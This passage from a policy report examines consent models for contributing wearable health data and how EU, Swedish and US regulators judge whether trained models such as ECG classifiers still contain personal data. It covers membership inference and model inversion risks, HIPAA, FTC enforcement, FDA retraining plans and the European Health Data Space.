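These figures are hard to compare with actual behaviour. Google drew its five million people from users who had agreed to let it use their de-identified data to develop health and wellness products, and more than 278,000 people have joined the study from which Apple drew its volunteers. These totals show that many people will agree, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many saw the request and declined. Whether people click to agree also depends on more than their willingness, as Samsung Health's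 misleading warning shows.

### Opt-in, opt-out or a duty to contribute

Under an opt-in system, the maker trains only on data from people who have agreed. This fits the surveys, since someone who trusts a university with their heart rate may not trust a technology company with it. The main objection is that volunteers are unrepresentative, as Erturk and colleagues acknowledge of Apple's volunteers. If people from a small group distrust the company and don't opt in, the model may continue to work poorly for them.

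An opt-out system includes everyone who doesn't object. Its supporters can argue that many people would be happy to contribute but never open the settings page, and that including them makes the data more representative. But in one survey, two-thirds of respondents were unwilling to share health data with technology companies, so not objecting is weak evidence of agreement. An opt-out system also still leaves out people who can't afford the watch.

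The scaling results also weaken the case for opt-out sharing. If a device maker has 10 million customers and only 5% opt in, it still has 500,000 contributors, and SensorFM achieved nearly all of its measured gain with that many. The maker would still lack particular kinds of people, but it can ask them directly. Google's health studies did this on a small scale, offering participants free blood-test results, a $25 shopping code or an 11.5% chance of a $50 gift card. One of these studies aimed to recruit more people from under-represented groups.

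The argument for a duty to contribute data is about fairness. A patient whose watch detects atrial fibrillation benefits from other people's recordings, so refusing to contribute any looks like free-riding. The argument is strongest for a public health service that shares the results with everyone, and weaker for a company that sells them.

However, a duty to share data would distribute the burden badly. The typical wearer's recordings add almost nothing to a model that already has half a million contributors, so the most useful recordings would come from people with rare conditions, who may also face the greatest risk of exposure. A duty also presupposes that patients would benefit, and Lunde found that researchers had tested very few AI devices for patient benefit.

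## How regulators have judged the risk

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to personal data, which means information about an identifiable person. A heart recording with a name on it qualifies. A trained model is harder to classify because it is a file of numbers, but it may still reveal something about the people whose data trained it. If the model counts as personal data, a company needs a legal ground to send it to another hospital or to a million watches, and those people may be able to demand its deletion. The GDPR doesn't restrict what the company does with an anonymous model. The regulation doesn't mention trained models, so regulators have had to decide when they count as personal data.

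### The Swedish hospital pilot

In autumn 2022, the Swedish privacy authority, IMY, advised two public healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, on their plan to use federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Under the design described in IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), each provider would train a model on details such as its patients' sex, age and length of stay, and share only the model's weights through a central server. The pilot consisted mainly of workshops on the law and used no real patient data.

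IMY found that each provider could probably train on its own patients' records. Sweden's Patient Data Act lets providers use records to improve the quality of their care, and IMY thought this could include developing an AI tool, although lawmakers did not have AI in mind.

IMY found a problem with exchanging the weights, which it concluded might retain information about patients. By sharing them, each provider could therefore be disclosing patient data to the other. Swedish law generally makes such data secret, even between two public bodies. IMY did not assess whether any exception to secrecy applied, so it neither approved nor prohibited the exchange.

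The conclusion is based on two attacks in which one provider uses the shared model and its own records to learn about the other's patients. In membership inference, the attacker runs real patient records of its own and invented ones through the shared model, then trains a second model to tell from the outputs which records were in the training data. It then tries other plausible patients. If the second model flags one who isn't the attacker's own, that patient presumably belongs to the other provider. Since everyone in the training data had heart failure, a match reveals that the patient had it too. The providers estimated that an attack would take a specialist a couple of weeks and would work only in some cases.

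IMY's report gives no success rates, and both attacks look weaker than IMY suggests. In the first, the known members of the training data are real patients and the known non-members are invented, so the second model may learn only to recognise realistic patients. In the second, which IMY calls model inversion, the attacker adjusts an invented patient's details until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, then concludes that such a patient was probably in the training data. But a good model should predict readmission for any sufficiently ill patient, even one it never trained on. The report shows that a leak was conceivable but doesn't establish that it was likely. IMY's threshold was low because it asked only whether it could rule out disclosure.

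Valadi and colleagues write that IMY's review kept the project from being extended, despite the project's potential to improve care. They describe the concern as gradient inversion, but IMY's report covers two other attacks. Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software and so has an interest in showing that regulators can be too cautious. A sixth works at AI Sweden, the national AI centre that supported the pilot, so the team may also have known directly why the pilot ended.

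IMY's finding was guidance and applied only to this design. The authority said other forms of federated learning might not have the same problem, and suggested looking into simpler models, less training and differential privacy. AI Sweden later took part in LeakPro, a project whose software tests models for leaks. According to AI Sweden's *Five years of information-driven healthcare*, LeakPro followed from the work with IMY.

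Swedish official opinion has since become more favourable to such methods. The clearest statement comes from a government inquiry rather than from IMY. *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), by Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, concludes that public bodies can already use privacy-enhancing technologies, including federated learning, under existing law, provided they have a legal basis for any personal data they process. It also proposes that the government should commission work on differential privacy in health care. These are recommendations to ministers and do not change the law.

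IMY has moved in the same direction. It has advised Sweden to invest in privacy-enhancing technology and to reduce legal uncertainty through clearer guidance, according to a Swedish parliamentary document. In a December 2025 report on custody cases, *Vidarebehandling av personuppgifter i vårdnadsärenden för att träna en AI-modell*, IMY thought that training a model on existing case files was probably incompatible with the purpose for which officials had collected them, but could be lawful if the people concerned were told about it and could opt out. This view doesn't reverse the finding that a model's weights can contain patient data.

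### The European test for an anonymous model

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, adopted a common test in Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024, after a request from the Irish authority (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *EDPB publishes opinion on processing of personal data*). The opinion guides how authorities apply the GDPR, but it isn't legislation. It holds that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (quoted in Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*). Authorities therefore have to judge each model separately.

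According to slides from the EDPB (2025), a model can be called anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data used in training directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* gives the standard as an "insignificant" likelihood and says the assessment must account for membership inference and inversion attacks.

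A maker can support its claim with evidence of how it chose and reduced the data, trained the model and limited the outputs. The EDPB's slides also list audits, documentation and tests against particular attacks, including membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* adds that authorities should consider older EU guidance on anonymisation, which covers whether someone can single out a person, link records about them or infer something new.

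Including membership inference makes the test much stricter. A watch maker must show both that nobody can rebuild an ECG from its model and that the model is very unlikely to reveal who contributed data.

The opinion sets no number for "insignificant", and whether a model passes could depend on whether risk is averaged across people or measured for each person. The medical models that Knolle and colleagues attacked would look safe on average, although a few patients in every dataset were highly exposed. A per-person measure seems a better fit for a law that gives rights to individuals, but it would be hard for many accurate models to pass.

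Under the GDPR, an attack also matters only if someone is reasonably likely to use its methods, given their cost and the time they take. This helps a hospital that keeps its model on a guarded server more than it helps a watch maker that puts its model in a phone app, because attackers can copy models out of apps.

Under the opinion, if a company trains a model unlawfully but the finished model is anonymous, the earlier breach doesn't make the model's later use unlawful under the GDPR, though authorities can still penalise the breach itself. If the model still contains personal data, an authority could restrict its use or, in some cases, order its deletion. The opinion doesn't analyse the GDPR's additional restrictions on health data, so it leaves more legal questions open for the maker of a heart monitor than for most AI developers.

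IMY now refers to this test too. Fylgia's *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026) describes guidance that IMY published in June 2026 on who is legally responsible when an organisation fine-tunes an existing model. According to datenrecht.ch's *Schwedische Datenschutzbehörde*, the guidance points to Opinion 28/2024 for models trained on personal data. A clinic that adapts a maker's ECG model to its own patients would also need to settle who is legally responsible.

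### A court ruling and a proposed change to the law

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal data for one recipient but not for another, depending on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The case involved comments from shareholders and creditors that the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent to the consultancy Deloitte with code numbers in place of names.

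Authorities must follow the ruling when they interpret the GDPR, but the case did not concern AI. If courts apply the same reasoning to models, a file's legal status could depend on who holds it. The Swedish model might be personal data for the partner hospital, which has similar patients and could hire a specialist, but anonymous for a company with no patient records to compare it with.

The European Commission proposed going further in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under the proposal, data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if it could be used to identify someone. The EDPB objected, as did the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who oversees the EU's own institutions. He warned that the change "would significantly narrow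 the concept of personal data".

The member states rejected that part. Their negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, keeps the existing definition. White reports that it also adds standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. But the position would let developers train AI models on sensitive data under new safeguards, which could matter more to health device makers than the definition does. A heart recording would remain personal data, but makers might find it easier to train on it lawfully. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, calls the position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans that creates massive loopholes for AI companies.

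None of this is law yet. The Council can negotiate a final text only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position. In its *Ranking* (2026), noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy alone. On 17 November, an article listed on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page (2026) still described the GDPR changes as plans. For now, the existing definition, the court's ruling and the EDPB's test apply.

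### Which wearable data HIPAA covers

In the United States, the rules for health sensor data depend first on who holds the data. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient data on their behalf. It doesn't apply to a watch maker just because its watch records a heartbeat, so HIPAA can cover an ECG held by a hospital but not the same ECG held by the watch maker.

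| Situation | Does HIPAA apply? |
|---|---|
| A hospital's bedside monitor records a patient | Yes |
| A clinic prescribes a patch, and the maker analyses the signal for the clinic | Yes, for the clinic and the maker |
| A wearer's watch sends an ECG to the maker's server | Usually not |
| The wearer sends that ECG to a cardiologist | Yes for the cardiologist's copy, but still not for the maker's |
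| An employer runs a step-count programme | Yes if it is part of a group health plan, but not if the employer offers it directly |

HIPAA stops applying to health data once a hospital has properly de-identified it, so the hospital may then share the data or let a company train models on it. The hospital can de-identify data in two ways. The Safe Harbor method requires it to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers, device serial numbers and all dates more precise than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what is left. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is "very small".

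HIPAA's Safe Harbor list of 18 identifiers was written in 2000 and suits text records better than waveforms. It includes "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints" and any other unique identifying characteristic, but doesn't mention heartbeats or gait. If an ECG counts as a biometric identifier, a hospital can't share it under Safe Harbor. If it doesn't, the hospital can remove the name and publish the full waveform, even though the waveform can identify the patient.

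Safe Harbor also allows hospitals to publish facts that narrow the search for a person. Na and colleagues identified most adults in a survey using six demographic facts, such as income and country of birth. A hospital may publish all six, except for exact ages over 89.

Expert certification suits sensor data better, because the expert can run a linkage attack on the recordings before the hospital releases them. But a "very small" risk is as vague a standard as the EDPB's "insignificant", and two experts could reach different conclusions about the same archive. HIPAA also has no rule on whether a model trained on patient records is itself a patient record. A hospital that sends its weights to another hospital has to decide this without an equivalent of the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024.

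### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers much of what HIPAA leaves out. Federal law lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including a company's failure to keep its privacy promises. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps and makers of connected devices to tell customers about a breach. Amendments that took effect in July 2024 make clear that a breach includes a company's own unauthorised disclosure of data.

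In 2023, the FTC alleged that Easy Healthcare, the company behind the ovulation-tracking app Premom, had shared users' health data with other firms, including for advertising, without getting users' permission or notifying them. Easy Healthcare agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty and to stop sharing health data for advertising. These terms don't address what recipients may have already learned from the data.

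An earlier case involved Kurbo, an app from WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) that recorded children's weight, food and physical activity. The US government, acting for the FTC, alleged that the company had collected data from children under 13 without properly informing their parents and getting consent. A 2022 settlement required WW to pay $1.5 million, delete the improperly collected data and destroy any models or algorithms developed with it.

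The Kurbo order treated the model as a benefit the company should not keep, whether or not anyone could extract a child's data from it. Under the EDPB's approach, a company can keep an anonymous model that was trained unlawfully, so the American remedy can be harsher, though it applies only to a company that settles or loses a case. The order doesn't bind other makers, but it shows that if they collect recordings without valid consent, they could later lose the model as well as the recordings.

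Some states go further than federal law. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most businesses since March 2024, covers vital signs, biometric data and health information inferred by algorithms. A company needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond the product or service the customer requested, so training a better model for future customers would probably need separate consent. Customers can sue over violations. California and Colorado also gave special protection to neural data in 2024, which matters to makers of brain-wave headbands.

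California comes closest to directly addressing whether a model can contain personal information. An amendment to its main privacy law, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This wording clearly covers a generator that reproduces a patient's ECG. It is less clear whether it covers a classifier that outputs only "atrial fibrillation", even if an attacker can use its confidence scores to work out who was in the training data. The EDPB's test explicitly includes that attack.

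### Rules for retraining a medical device

The FDA judges whether medical devices are safe and effective. It doesn't enforce HIPAA, and most of its advice on AI is guidance, which isn't binding even when final. However, a 2022 law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to show the FDA how they will find and fix security flaws, and to list the software components in each device.

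A draft guidance document from January 2025 deals with AI more directly. It recommends that makers consider threats to a model such as data leakage, in which an attacker obtains training data or patients' inputs, and model inversion, in which an attacker infers details from the model or copies it. It also recommends that makers explain and test their controls. The draft treats these threats as part of cybersecurity and sets no limit on an attack AUC or on ε, so a maker could follow it by encrypting its files and testing its servers, without measuring how exposed each contributor is.

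The FDA's rules on retraining have a firmer basis. Congress authorised the advance approval of planned changes in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
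- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

For example, the maker of an ECG patch might plan to retrain its model every six months on new recordings, and to release an update only if it still detects at least 98% of atrial fibrillation cases in a fixed test set. If the update passes, the maker can send it to every patch without applying to the regulator again, but it will usually need a new application to make the model detect a different disease.

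Approval of a plan gives the maker no right to anyone's recordings, so the maker still needs consent or another legal ground wherever privacy law requires one. Retraining can also change the privacy risk. A model might pass an attack test in January and then memorise a rare rhythm from a recording added in June, while its diagnostic AUC stays the same or improves. A maker could add a limit on membership inference to its own protocol, so that an update fails if it exposes too many contributors, just as it would if it were inaccurate.

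### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, a binding EU regulation in force since March 2025, will also let researchers use health data without taking it away. Most of its rules on research begin to apply in March 2029, when holders of health data will have to make it available for approved purposes, including training and testing algorithms. The rules cover data that medical devices generate automatically and data from wellness apps, so a watch maker may have to supply recordings it now keeps to itself. They will extend to genetic and clinical trial data in March 2031.

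A researcher will apply to a national access body for a permit. If the body agrees, the researcher will work on the data inside a secure environment that controls and logs access. The researcher will get anonymised data where that is enough for the research, and pseudonymised data otherwise. The regulation forbids users to re-identify anyone, or to use the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance. Patients can opt out of most of these uses without giving a reason.

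Vinnova's *System demo, Analysis, Resource efficiency, Data sharing, Privacy, Beneficial* describes a Swedish project, completed in October 2025, which found that decentralised processing was technically feasible and could help meet the Health Data Space's privacy requirements. Federated learning could therefore have a role in the new system, although IMY's finding three years earlier had cast doubt on it in Sweden.

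Researchers will be allowed to take only non-personal data out of the secure environment. This protects the recordings well, but a researcher who trains a model there will want to take the model out. The access body will then have to decide whether the model is anonymous, much as IMY did with the hospitals' weights. It will also have to decide whether to judge this by the average risk or by the risk to each patient.
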